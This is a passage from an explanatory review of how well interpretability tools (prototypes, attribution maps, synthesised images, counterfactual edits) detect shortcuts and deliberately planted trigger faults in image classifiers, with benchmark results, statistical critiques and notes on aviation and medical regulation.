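Stored prototypes can reveal a shortcut when it is a visible object in one place. Elhadri and colleagues show that PIP-Net, trained to classify skin lesions, learned a prototype for the coloured patches that appear only in benign images. Anyone who looks through the prototypes can spot the shortcut without having suspected the patches. The compression traces in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment were much harder to find because they had no recognisable shape or location.

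A person can also try to remove such a prototype. Elhadri and colleagues describe ProtoPDebug, which lets users mark prototypes as misleading and adds a penalty to keep the network from learning them again. Removing prototypes can reduce accuracy if people reject features that are useful but look strange. It is also difficult when one prototype mixes several concepts. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes a method that splits a mixed prototype in two after users sort its patches into two groups.

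Setting a prototype's weight to zero changes each class score by an amount that can be calculated exactly. This does not prove that the shortcut is gone, because the other prototypes depend on the same convolutional layers and their similarities may still change when a coloured patch is present. Different training runs produce different prototypes, as Elhadri and colleagues note, so a retrained network needs to be inspected again even if its accuracy has not changed.

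## How often feature analyses find a known fault

If a malignant prototype has no pen marks in it, either the classifier doesn't use ink or the tool failed to show that it does. With an ordinary classifier, researchers don't know which is true, so they can't measure how often the tool is right. To measure this, they plant a fault by training a classifier to make a false association they have chosen. They then run the tool and check whether people can name the association from the pictures it produces.

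### Twelve planted faults

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 faults in one ResNet-50. They took a network already trained on ImageNet, altered a small share of the training photographs, and trained the network for two more passes through the data. Each fault has a trigger, which sets it off, and a target, which is the wrong class that the network then predicts.

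| Kind of trigger | Example | Photographs altered per fault | How often the triggers work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the photograph | Smiley face → bullfrog | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole photograph | Elephant skin → ice cream | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% |
| Object that is naturally present | Fork → cicada | About 1 in 1,500 | 31–43% |

For the natural-object faults, the team changed only the labels. Half of the patch and style faults each work on only one class of photograph. For example, a green star makes the network label wallets as orangutans. Accuracy on clean photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points, which an owner would probably not notice without the original network for comparison.

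### Attribution maps with the trigger in view

Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution methods on an easy version of the task, using photographs that already contained a patch trigger. They made maps for 100 photographs on the ResNet-50 and on a VGG19 with the same patch faults, and measured the pixel-by-pixel correlation between each map and the true position of the patch. They also ran a simple edge detector for comparison.

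Most of the methods did little or no better than the edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers one region of the image at a time and records how the output changes, beat it consistently. Five others, including LIME and the plain gradient, were modestly better on average.

This measure is strict. If the smiley's mouth is enough to set off the fault, a map that marks only the mouth is right about the network but gets a low score. But the test was also easier than looking for an unknown fault, because it used photographs containing the trigger, which people often won't have in a real search.

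### Recognising a trigger from synthesised images

The main experiment tested nine methods that synthesise images without photographs of the trigger. Some were versions of the class prototype, including Olah's Fourier recipe. The others optimise a small patch that, when added to photographs of other things, makes the classifier assign them to the target class. The most elaborate of these make the patch with an image generator, so it tends to look like an object.

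Casper and colleagues made 100 images per fault with each method and kept the 10 that best met that method's objective. They then asked 1,000 people to pick the trigger from eight options. For each of the nine methods, 100 people saw only that method's images, and the last 100 people saw the images from all nine together.

Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best single method, people were right 49% of the time, a figure that Casper and colleagues give in their report on a later competition. With the same correction for guessing as before, the share k of people who knew the answer satisfies

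k + (1 − k)/8 = 0.49, so k = (0.49 − 0.125)/0.875 ≈ 0.42

The best methods were SNAFUE, related methods that used an image generator, and a class prototype whose pixels come from a small network that turns coordinates into colours. The Fourier recipe had no convincing success. Visualising the ten internal units that most raised the target's score worked less well than visualising the score itself, perhaps because most of those units had little to do with the trigger.

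No method helped people with the style triggers. If people were guessing on those four faults, the overall average of 49% means they were right about 67% of the time on the other eight, or 63% after correcting for guesses. The 42% is therefore an average over faults that people could often identify and faults they could not identify at all.

Showing the images from all nine methods gave the highest score overall, but not by a statistically significant margin. This suggests that the methods tend to miss the same faults.

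### The 2024 competition

Casper and colleagues then invited others to beat 49% on the same 12 faults. Entrants supplied ten images or captions per fault, and 100 people again chose among eight options. Yun and colleagues set a new record with a modified version of one of the generator methods. Tagade and Rumbelow's Prototype Generation came last of the four entries on MIT CSAIL's results page, *Challenges and Prizes*.

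The second-placed entry, FEUD, synthesises a patch, has one model describe it in words, and has an image generator redraw it to fit the description. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, give its results for each trigger. (TrojAI was a US intelligence research programme on planted faults.)

| Patch | Correct | Style | Correct | Natural object | Correct |
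|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clownfish | 92% | Jellybeans | 27% | Sandwich | 88% |
| Smiley face | 82% | Jaguar | 13% | Fork | 85% |
| Green star | 45% | Elephant skin | 5% | Donut | 76% |
| Strawberry | 17% | Wood grain | 5% | Apple | 3% |

The average is 45%, or about 37% after correcting for guesses. That is below the best result of 2023, and the ranking implies that Prototype Generation scored lower still. For the style triggers, the average is 12.5%, the same as guessing.

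A fault that changes the prediction more often is not always easier to find. Only 5% of people identified elephant skin, which changes the prediction every time, while 88% identified a sandwich, which changes it 37% of the time. The scores of 3% and 5% are well below chance, so the images must have led people to wrong answers. The caption for the jaguar trigger described a dog standing in the grass, and the target class was the vizsla, a breed of dog. The ordinary features of the class had apparently appeared in place of the trigger, even though FEUD penalises resemblance to the target class. Tagade and Rumbelow had the same problem, even after switching to cosine similarity.

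The competition also had four secret triggers, all natural objects, which entrants could identify by any method. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

| Entry | Secret triggers named | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | 4 | None |
| Nicolson's TextCAVs | 4 | None |
| Prototype Generation | 3 | Christmas tree for potted plant |
| FEUD | 3 | Basket for carrot |
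| Nguyen, using SNAFUE | 1 | Barrel, white dog, boxing gloves |

Three out of four is a good result for Prototype Generation, since there were no answer options to choose from. It suggests that people who know a method well can learn more from its images than crowdworkers do. But with only four triggers, a method with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99% could plausibly get three right.

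The entrants also knew the faults existed, and both entries that named all four triggers compared the faulty network with a clean one. TextCAVs measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept given in words, such as "carrot", and looks for concepts that matter to the faulty network but not to an ordinary ImageNet network. Yun and colleagues looked for differences between the two networks' predictions. A hospital whose classifier learned a shortcut from the hospital's own slides has no clean version to compare it with.

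### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied faults closer to the ones a hospital might encounter. They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to images it had assigned to other classes moved more than 85% of them into the class trained with that signal. They counted a network as sound if the figure was below 10% for every signal and class.

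They compared attribution maps with an ideal map that marks only the signal, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. For hand X-rays with the tag, maps from the faulty network scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method. Maps from the sound network also marked the tag, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient scored 0.71 on the faulty network and 0.76 on the sound one. A map that marks the tag therefore does not show whether the network relied on it.

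None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the person checking knew about it.

A person who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing the two networks' maps for clean hand X-rays. The similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation but 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods, which is weak on the paper's scale. But separately trained networks often produce different maps, and a difference in how the maps mark the bones of a hand does not reveal a tag that isn't in the picture.

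They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they would be to recommend a dog classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some of the participants knew that there might be a shortcut. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Not warned, sound model | Not warned, faulty model | Warned, sound model | Warned, faulty model |
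|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad (an attribution map) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV (sensitivity to chosen concepts) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been warned and who used TCAV rejected the faulty model. TCAV needs someone to name the concept first, so they were confirming a suspicion. The paper concludes that none of the methods was effective without a warning. That is slightly too harsh, because two of the explanations made people less confident in the faulty model, though not enough to reject it. With those explanations, the median rating was 4 for the sound model and 3 for the faulty one, while people without any explanation gave both a 4.

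*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds with a different way to score explanations when the shortcut is unknown, and argues that some explanations may be effective after all.

### Whether a faulty model's pictures look unusual

A tool might still be useful if its pictures merely looked odd for a faulty model, without identifying the fault. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested this with 24 abnormal versions of ResNet-50 and 12 normal ones that differed only in their random starting weights. For each picture they computed

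anomaly score = (average distance to the normal models' pictures) / (average distance among the normal models' pictures)

The distance comes from a network that approximates human judgements of how different two images look. A method counted as detecting an abnormal model if the model's average score over 50 photographs was higher than that of every normal model. Another normal model, scored the same way, would have about a 1 in 13 chance of scoring higher than all the others.

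Ten of the abnormal models had stark anomalies. Developers had trained them on noisy, restyled or deliberately perturbed images, and most had noticeably lower accuracy. The other 14 had subtle anomalies: six had planted triggers, four were trained on images with the class number printed in the corner, three were trained without any images of one class, and one was trained on images in which all faces were blurred.

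| Method | Stark anomalies detected | Subtle anomalies detected |
|---|---|---|
| Caricatures | 10 of 10 | 7 of 14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10 of 10 | 5 of 14 |
| Guided backpropagation | 9 of 10 | 6 of 14 |
| GradCAM | 9 of 10 | 4 of 14 |
| Guided GradCAM | 9 of 10 | 4 of 14 |

Caricatures are the closest of these methods to class prototypes. The program synthesises an image whose internal activity at some layer exaggerates that of a given photograph. Caricatures exposed all six planted triggers, but exposed the printed class numbers in only one of the four models trained with them. Integrated Gradients exposed one of the six triggers and the printed numbers in all four models.

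No method detected the three models with a missing class, although these models got every image of that class wrong. Denain and Steinhardt suggest that most features are shared between classes, so leaving out one class hardly changes what the network learns.

They also tested whether the anomaly score was higher for the photographs on which a model misbehaved, using the AUC, where 0.5 is chance. Only 31% of the results were above 0.7, and 54% fell between 0.4 and 0.6. The attribution methods scored 0.94 or more on planted triggers in every case. These scores don't really contradict the methods' poor results against the edge detector, because a map can change a lot when a trigger appears without outlining the trigger accurately.

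Denain and Steinhardt designed these tests to be easy. Real models differ in much more than their starting weights, and half of the planted triggers appeared in 30% to 50% of the training images. A method's failure on these tests is therefore more informative than its success.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Newer work has moved from showing people pictures towards using a program to run the experiments. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes 130 models built with known faults of 18 types, such as a vase detector that responds more strongly when there are flowers in the vase. An agent running on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposes a fault and generates or edits images to test for it. It then makes ten images that should score high if the model has that fault and ten that should score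 low. If the scores of the two sets don't separate, the agent starts again, for up to ten rounds, and a full run costs about $3.

The agent's descriptions predicted the models' behaviour better than those of earlier automated methods, but weaker faults were harder to describe. Ten extra models with two faults each gave the most useful result for a safety analyst. When a model needed both attributes, such as a bench detector that responds only to wooden benches on a beach, the agent found both in four cases out of five. When either attribute was enough, it found both in only one case out of five, probably because it stopped after finding the first. The horse and the watermark posed the same problem for masks, so a classifier with one confirmed shortcut may well have another that the analysis missed.

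These faults are simulated. Each model combines an object detector with a second detector that lowers the score when the attribute is absent, so no network had to learn the association. The language model is also old, and a newer one would probably do better.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) used networks that had learned their shortcuts from data. The conditions were meant to resemble medical work, with few images and very few that break the false pattern. To find the affected images, they used SpRAy, which sorts attribution maps into clusters so that a person can inspect one strategy at a time. SpRAy worked less well when the features were complex or the groups were very unequal in size. For example, if only a handful of malignant slides have no ink on them, those slides may barely form a cluster.

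False alarms are also a problem. Reese and colleagues report that the TrojAI programme's automatic detectors often flagged models in which nobody had planted a trigger. Some of these models had learned shortcuts that worked much like planted triggers. A benchmark counts such detections as false alarms, but the model's owner would want to know about the shortcuts.

### What a clean result is worth

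Suppose 1,000 hospitals each analyse a classifier, and 100 of the classifiers have a serious shortcut. Suppose also that the analysis finds 42% of the shortcuts, as in the best result of 2023, and raises a false alarm for 10% of the sound classifiers.

- Of the 100 faulty classifiers, the analysis catches 42 and passes 58.
- Of the 900 sound ones, it flags 90 and passes 810.

The analysis passes 868 classifiers, of which 58 are faulty, so a clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 7%. An alarm is more informative, since 42 of the 132 flagged classifiers are faulty, or 32%. That is good reason to test the suspected feature, though most alarms would still be false.

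This calculation is only illustrative. The 10% figures are assumptions, and the 42% comes from people who knew that there was a trigger and had the right answer in front of them among eight options. Changing the assumptions gives:

| Chance of a fault beforehand | Faults found | False alarms | Chance of a fault after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42% | 10% | 7% |
| 10% | 63% (patches and objects only) | 10% | 4% |
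| 10% | 10% (no better than chance) | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 42% | 30% | 8% |
| 30% | 42% | 10% | 22% |
| 10% | 92% | 10% | 1% |

The third row roughly describes style triggers, for which a clean result is no evidence that the model is free of the fault. For a clean result to lower the chance of a fault to 1%, the analysis would have to find about 92% of faults. A second clean result from another tool would lower the chance from 7% to about 4% if the two tools' misses were independent, but the small gain from combining nine methods suggests that they are not.

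### Why real faults may be harder or easier to find

Casper and colleagues warn that planting a trigger tends to link it unusually strongly to its target, so real faults may be much harder to find. They also chose triggers that most people would recognise at once, whereas real shortcuts such as compression traces may not be recognisable. A planted trigger is usually out of place, like a fork in a picture of a cicada, so it attracts more attention than a real shortcut such as grass in a picture of a cow. And an analyst of a real classifier doesn't know which class to look at, or whether there is anything to find.

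On the other hand, some real shortcuts are far more common than a trigger in one image in 3,000. An analyst could have noticed the coloured patches in the skin archive just by looking through the photographs. A pathologist also knows what should not be on a slide, and can test a vague suspicion, which the people in these surveys could not do.

SNAFUE provides some direct evidence about faults that nobody planted. It synthesises patches that make a network misclassify photographs of one class as another, searches a large collection for natural images that cause similar activity inside the network, and pastes these into real photographs to see whether the prediction changes. Casper and colleagues ran it on an ordinary ResNet-18 for 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes. They found, for example, that pasting a cat onto an envelope could make the network classify the envelope as a carton. Of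 the 50,000 natural images selected, 6.9% changed at least half of the photographs they were tried on to the intended class. The figure for patches cut from photographs of the target class itself was 10.4%, so the unrelated objects found by the search worked about two-thirds as often. Nobody knows how many such faults the network has in total, so these figures don't show what share of them the search missed.

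## Testing a suspected feature and stating a safety claim

When a picture suggests that a classifier relies on the wrong feature, researchers need to test this on real photographs. Tagade and Rumbelow did so for two of their prototypes, and their tests show how much one can conclude from such a picture.

### Academic gowns and skin colour

Tagade and Rumbelow generated a prototype for the ImageNet class "academic gown" from ResNet-18, and it prominently showed a light-skinned face. They predicted that the classifier would recognise gowns more often on lighter-skinned than on darker-skinned people. They collected 50 photographs of each group from the internet and tried to keep the two sets similar in image quality, setting and size. The classifier was right for 72.5% of the lighter-skinned group and 60% of the darker-skinned group.

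The gap of 12.5 percentage points is in the predicted direction, but samples this small often produce such gaps by chance. Its standard error is

√(0.725 × 0.275/50 + 0.6 × 0.4/50) ≈ 0.094

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, from about −6 to +31 points. The true gap could therefore be very large, or it could slightly favour darker-skinned people. If it really is 12.5 points, a test of this size has only about a 27% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. To have an 80% chance, Tagade and Rumbelow would have needed about

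(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.725 × 0.275 + 0.6 × 0.4)/0.125² ≈ 220

photographs in each group.

The groups were probably not exactly 50 photographs each, because 72.5% of 50 is 36.25. A result of 29 out of 40 would give exactly 72.5%, and 37 out of 51 would round to it. With 40 in each group, the interval would be about −8 to +33 points. This changes little, but reporting the counts would have avoided the doubt.

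Even a clear gap would be only weak evidence that the prototype was informative. A guess about the direction has a 50% chance of being right, and someone who knew that lighter-skinned people are over-represented in many photo collections could have made the same prediction without a prototype. Tagade and Rumbelow report that the ImageNet training photographs have this imbalance. A fairer test would compare predictions from people who had and had not seen the prototype. It would also help to know how many prototypes Tagade and Rumbelow looked at before choosing these two.

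### Mortarboards with and without faces

The prototype for "mortarboard", the square graduation cap, showed a much weaker face than the gown prototype did. Tagade and Rumbelow therefore predicted that the classifier would tend to mistake a mortarboard for a gown if the photograph also showed a face. They made sure the photographs with faces contained no gowns.

| Photographs | Accuracy | Average probability of "mortarboard" | Average probability of "academic gown" |
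|---|---|---|---|
| Mortarboard without a face | 92.3% | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Mortarboard with a face | 70.5% | 0.67 | 0.25 |

The paper does not state the group sizes, and neither percentage is possible with exactly 50 photographs. If the counts were 48 out of 52 and 31 out of 44, the 95% interval for the gap would be about 7 to 37 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. But 92.3% could also be 12 out of 13, in which case an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.15 and chance would remain quite plausible.

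This prediction was more specific than the one about gowns, because it named the class that the classifier would choose by mistake. The probabilities support it. With a face in the picture, the average probability of "academic gown" rose by 0.20 and that of "mortarboard" fell by 0.10, so half of the rise came from "mortarboard" and half from the remaining classes.

With 220 photographs per group, Tagade and Rumbelow would have measured the gap more precisely, but they still could not have told whether the face caused it, because the groups may differ in other ways. A photograph of a mortarboard without a face is often a product photograph, with the cap large, central and on a plain background. On someone's head, the cap is usually smaller and tilted, with hair, shoulders and perhaps a crowd around it. The two groups of gown photographs may also differ in pose, lighting, gown colour or the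 websites they came from.

### Editing the same photograph twice

Paired edits control for many of these differences. The experimenter makes two versions of one photograph that differ only in the suspected feature, then runs both through the classifier. The pose, background and source are the same in both, so they cannot explain a difference in the output.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, provide a template for a better gown test, although they tested models that answer questions about images rather than classifiers. They took eight photographs of people in each of six occupations. They then used an AI image editor to make ten versions of each photograph, covering five races and two genders, and instructed it to leave the clothing, pose, lighting and background unchanged. In a check, 97.9%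 of the 480 images showed the intended race and gender. They also repeated one of their three tasks with other editors and found similar patterns.

The models still treated the versions differently, but which one they favored depended on the question. They tended to choose the male version when asked who earned more, and the female version when asked whom a user would feel more comfortable approaching. A claim about bias therefore has to specify the task as well as the feature.

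Pairing also makes a small sample go further, because photographs with the same result in both versions add little uncertainty. Let n be the number of photographs, b the number that the classifier gets right only in the lighter-skinned version, and c the number that it gets right only in the darker-skinned version. Then

gap = (b − c)/n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

With n = 50, b = 8 and c = 1, the gap is 14 points and the 95% interval is about 3 to 25. This interval is 22 points wide, narrower than Tagade and Rumbelow's interval of about 37 points, even though this comparison needs only half as many original photographs.

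### What else the edit changes

The advantage of paired edits depends on changing only one thing, which is hard to do with photographs of people. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) defines a counterfactual version of an image as one in which a sensitive attribute changes and everything the attribute does not cause stays the same. Changing a person's sex in a photograph would require altering features such as the beard and hairline while preserving the person's identity. The paper calls this impossible in practice and uses filtered AI-edited photographs instead.

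Image editors also make changes that nobody asked for. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) found lighter skin in 62–71% of edited portraits, depending on the editor. The rate was 72–75% for portraits of Indian and Black people and 44% for portraits of White people. An editor used to add or remove a gown might therefore also lighten the wearer's skin, and do so more often in one of the groups being compared.

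Medical images have the same problem. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) reports that a standard method for changing a disease finding in a chest X-ray also changed signs of the patient's race and sex. If the classifier's output then changes, the cause could be the disease finding, the demographic signs or both. The paper's method reduces these unintended changes.

Generating the whole image does not avoid the problem. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) tested models that score how appealing an image is. The models seemed to strongly favour lighter skin in generated faces, with an asymmetry of −0.211. In real photographs, the asymmetry was much smaller and in the opposite direction, at +0.032. The paper's title suggests that the models had responded to image quality rather than skin colour.

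It is sensible to run a control edit that should make no difference, as Nauta and colleagues did when they painted over random spots. For the gown test, the experimenter could ask the editor to redraw each face without changing its skin colour. If this lowers the classifier's accuracy by several points, the main edit needs to have a much larger effect. The same editor should make both versions, so that the experimenter does not compare an edited image with an untouched photograph.

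### Counterfactual images and skin-cancer classifiers

To make a paired edit, the experimenter must already suspect a feature. Most generators of counterfactual images instead start with an image and a desired classification, and search for a small, realistic change that produces that classification. People then look at what changed.

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used this approach to audit five skin-cancer classifiers, two of them from smartphone apps, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (May 2023). A journal published the study that December as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*. For each classifier, they trained a separate image generator on each of two image collections. Each generator produced a more benign and a more malignant version of each photograph. The training discouraged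 changes that did not move the classifier's output in the intended direction.

The team discarded pairs that did not change the classification or had visible artefacts. Two dermatologists then independently recorded the differences in thousands of pairs, viewed in random order and without knowing which version was which. For every classifier, the most common difference was darker pigmentation of the lesion, a sign dermatologists also use. But the malignant and benign versions also differed in hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and how pink the image was. Such features are hard to find with an ordinary mask because they are spread over much of the image or overlap the lesion.

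The frequency of a difference does not show how strongly that difference affects the score. As DeGrave and colleagues point out, the frequency also depends on how many photographs the feature is relevant to, what the generator tends to change, and what dermatologists notice. A subtle change might have a large effect and still go unrecorded.

They therefore tested pinkness separately by shifting the colours of 20,260 real images by known amounts and measuring the change in each classifier's output. Pinker images got more benign scores from a classifier called DeepDerm and more malignant scores from one called Scanoma, as the counterfactual images had suggested. The largest average change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output. This test gives much better evidence than the counterfactual images alone, because it does not rely on the generator or on anyone's description of the pictures.

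But they could run this check only for colour, because they knew of no reliable way to add other features, such as an irregular pigment pattern, without altering something else. The other features in the audit are well-supported suspicions, with less direct evidence than pinkness.

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* objects to using generators at all, because one model that nobody fully understands then explains another. In its tests, one type of generator turned different scans into very similar counterfactuals, which suggests that it had learned a single trick. The paper's own method works without a generator:

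1. Take a brain scan that the classifier labels healthy, and find the most similar scan that it labels as showing a tumour.
2. Find a minimal set of pixels that is both sufficient and necessary for the "tumour" label in the second scan.
3. In a small rectangle of the healthy scan, move the pixel values step by step towards the values in that set.
4. Stop when the classification changes. If it does not, try a larger rectangle.

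Within the distance limits the paper highlights, this worked for 85% of 560 brain scans and 67% of 277 skin images. The edited area doesn't have to look like a tumour, which the paper argues is acceptable because the aim is to examine the classifier, not the disease. This is reasonable, but it raises the same problem as unconstrained prototypes. If a grey patch produces the label "tumour", the classifier has a real weakness, but the patch may reveal little about how it classifies ordinary scans.

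### Testing the audit itself

In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (November 2026), Rahman, Islam and colleagues asked whether an audit with generated images can find what a classifier really uses. They trained a generator with seven settings, one for each item on a checklist that doctors use for skin lesions. They turned one setting from 0 to 1 and kept the other six and the starting noise fixed. A separate network measured what had changed in the image.

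The settings did not isolate single features. Turning up "pigmentation" raised the measured pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations, but it also raised the "blue-whitish veil", another item on the checklist, by 7.2, so either could be responsible for a rise in the melanoma score. A later analysis attributed only 3% to 18% of the rise to the veil. However, all the measured changes together explained 10% to 29% of the variation in the score's response, so unmeasured features may have contributed.

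To check the audit, the team trained control classifiers to detect one known feature each. They decided in advance that, for each control, turning up the setting for its known feature had to raise the score significantly, and more than any other setting did, from at least three of four starting combinations of settings. The audit failed this test because of the control for the veil. Only 41 of 33,126 images had a veil label of at least 0.5, so the images with "high" and "low" labels hardly differed in the veil. They differed more in their blood vessels, which the control had apparently learned to detect instead. The audit was probably right about what this control used, and the team's expected answer was wrong.

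Rahman and colleagues then built new controls from pairs of images that differed in one feature but were closely matched on the other six. The audit identified the right feature in all 16 of these controls, while TCAV, which measures sensitivity to chosen concepts, identified it in 11. The audit also succeeded in all 12 controls based on a second network's labels, although these covered only three of the four features. These tests are somewhat less convincing because the team designed them after the original test had failed, but it set the rules before running them.

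Another check used 18 classifiers trained on shuffled melanoma labels. These classifiers could not have learned what melanoma looks like, yet the score rose by a statistically significant amount in 13% of the tests on them. A significant response to an edit therefore does not by itself show that a classifier learned to use the feature as evidence of melanoma. An analyst who removes ink from slides should, if possible, test the same edits on a classifier trained on shuffled labels and compare the effects.

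The result for pigmentation passed this comparison. Increasing pigmentation raised the melanoma score in all 15 classifiers trained on one image archive, by an average of 3.12, and in all six trained on another, by an average of 4.01. If the score is the log-odds of melanoma, a rise of 3.12 raises a 10% probability to about 72%. Relative to the normal spread of each classifier's scores, the effect was about four times the average effect in classifiers trained on shuffled labels. The effect of regression structures, areas where part of the lesion has faded, did not replicate in the second archive's classifiers, where it was clearly positive in only one of the six.

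### Real photographs of the shortcut alone

It is sometimes possible to test a suspicion without editing anything, by finding photographs that contain the suspected feature but not the object. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, did this for ImageNet, and they also started from synthesised pictures. They used principal component analysis to write the score for class k as

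f_k(x) = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + constant

where each α is the contribution of one pattern of internal activity that varies among the training photographs of the class. For each of the ten most promising patterns, a program synthesised an image that maximised α, starting from plain grey. A person saw this image beside the five training photographs with the highest α, with heatmaps for all six, and decided whether the pattern was spurious.

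For "hummingbird", one synthesised image showed a bird feeder and no bird. One person checked all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours, and a second person reviewed every pattern the first had marked as spurious. They agreed on 322 spurious patterns in 233 classes.

The team then chose 100 of these features and collected 75 real photographs showing each feature without the object, such as feeders without hummingbirds. Classifiers often labelled these photographs as the object anyway, and two photographs of bees sitting on a feeder were even labelled "hummingbird". To compare classifiers, Neuhaus and colleagues calculated the chance that a photograph of the real object gets a higher class probability than one with only the spurious feature. A classifier that did not rely on the feature should score 1.

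| Classifier | Average over 100 features |
|---|---|
| The ResNet-50 used to find the features | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L, trained on ordinary ImageNet | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L, first trained on a larger version of ImageNet | 0.910 |

The features also affected classifiers that were not used to find them, so the training photographs are probably the main cause. The synthesised pictures came from a ResNet-50 specially trained to resist small changes to its input, because the same procedure produces meaningless noise with an ordinary network. Most of the classifiers tested were different networks, and only the tests on real photographs showed that the suspicion applied to them too.

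This is good evidence that a feature alone can be enough for a classification, and it involves no editing artefacts. But it does not show how often this would happen in use, because a photograph entered the collection only if at least two of four chosen classifiers had already misclassified it. The team also selected the 100 features, so the scores don't show how many of the 322 suspected features would have failed the test.

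The opposite test uses photographs of the object without the feature. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues found that a ResNet-50's error rate for monasteries was about 25 percentage points higher when there was little greenery. The error rate for purses rose from 31% to 42% when no buckle was visible. These associations don't show that the missing feature caused the errors, since a purse without a visible buckle may also be partly hidden or photographed from behind. The features came from a separate network, and Singla and colleagues note that the tested classifier may not represent them internally.

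Testing a classifier on photographs from elsewhere does not replace these tests either. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that systems that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on shortcuts and failed in new hospitals. The researchers warn that even a good result on outside data would not show that a system relies on signs of disease, because the same shortcut may work there.

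### Feature pictures for a certification reviewer

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) made feature pictures part of a formal safety case in aviation. They studied a vision transformer that locates the four corners of a runway in an image. The model outputs positions rather than classes, but the argument would be much the same for a classifier.

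They rewrote the network's internal activity as combinations of 512 features, using a method with the same purpose as a sparse autoencoder. The images came from four sources with different visual styles: a flight simulator, Google Earth Studio and two satellite services. The team called a feature "contentful" if it was active about equally often in all four, and "stylistic" otherwise. They set the dividing line at the median, so half of the features were contentful by definition.

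To estimate how much the output relied on feature j, they calculated

reliance = ‖W·d_j‖ × average of |x_j|

where d_j is the feature's direction, W the weights of the output layer, and x_j the feature's strength. Contentful features accounted for 82% of the total. The paper also shows the image patches that most strongly activate four contentful and four stylistic features. The contentful ones show runway markings and edges, and Valentin and colleagues describe this as visual evidence that a certification reviewer can inspect directly.

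The pictures and the 82% reliance score support the fairly narrow claim that features active across all four image sources carry most of the weight, and that the ones shown look relevant to landing. They are weak evidence that the network is reliable. A second version of the network, trained from scratch, had a statistically indistinguishable reliance score of 80%, but its median error was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first. The paper acknowledges that the score cannot explain this difference.

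The 82% may also be less impressive than it looks, because features that are active nearly everywhere score highly partly because they are active so often, and they are more likely to count as contentful. A fair comparison would be the contentful features' share of total activity before applying the output weights. The team had not yet switched off individual features to see how the predicted corners moved, and names this as future work. It also selected the displayed features to some extent. It notes that if all four sources shared an artefact, such as clear skies, a feature that responded to it would count as contentful.

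The study also proposes a monitor that would run during flight and reject a prediction if too few relevant features are active. Using 34 features, it distinguished images with a runway from images without one very well (an AUC of 0.96). This supports using it to detect a missing runway. The test did not cover cases where the runway is in view but the network puts its corners in the wrong place, which a pilot would also want to know about.

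### What regulators ask for

According to Valentin and colleagues, large aircraft must have no more than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. Supporting that rate with 95% confidence by testing alone would require about three billion hours without a failure. In its 2024 guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency therefore asks for evidence about how developers train and check a network. The guidance also covers monitoring of the input, the output and the system's "situation representation", which Valentin and colleagues take to mean the network's internal features. They say it is still an open problem how to provide this last kind of evidence for neural networks. A set of feature pictures could contribute to it, but would not meet the requirement alone.

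Regulators in the United States, Canada and Britain published joint transparency principles for medical devices in June 2024. They ask makers to communicate a device's intended use, development and performance, and its logic "when available". The principles are not binding and do not prescribe prototypes, masks or any other explanation. DeGrave and colleagues recommend that regulators look closely at the images used to evaluate a device, and at its performance across skin tones, cameras and lighting. Feature analysis can suggest which of these to examine first.

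Tagade and Rumbelow mention a "right to explanation" in EU law as one reason for their work. The 2024 AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions that significantly affect them, including the role the AI system played. A class prototype would not satisfy this because it does not explain any particular decision. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. It does not specify how to achieve this, so a developer who submits a feature picture still has to show that it helps users interpret and use the output.

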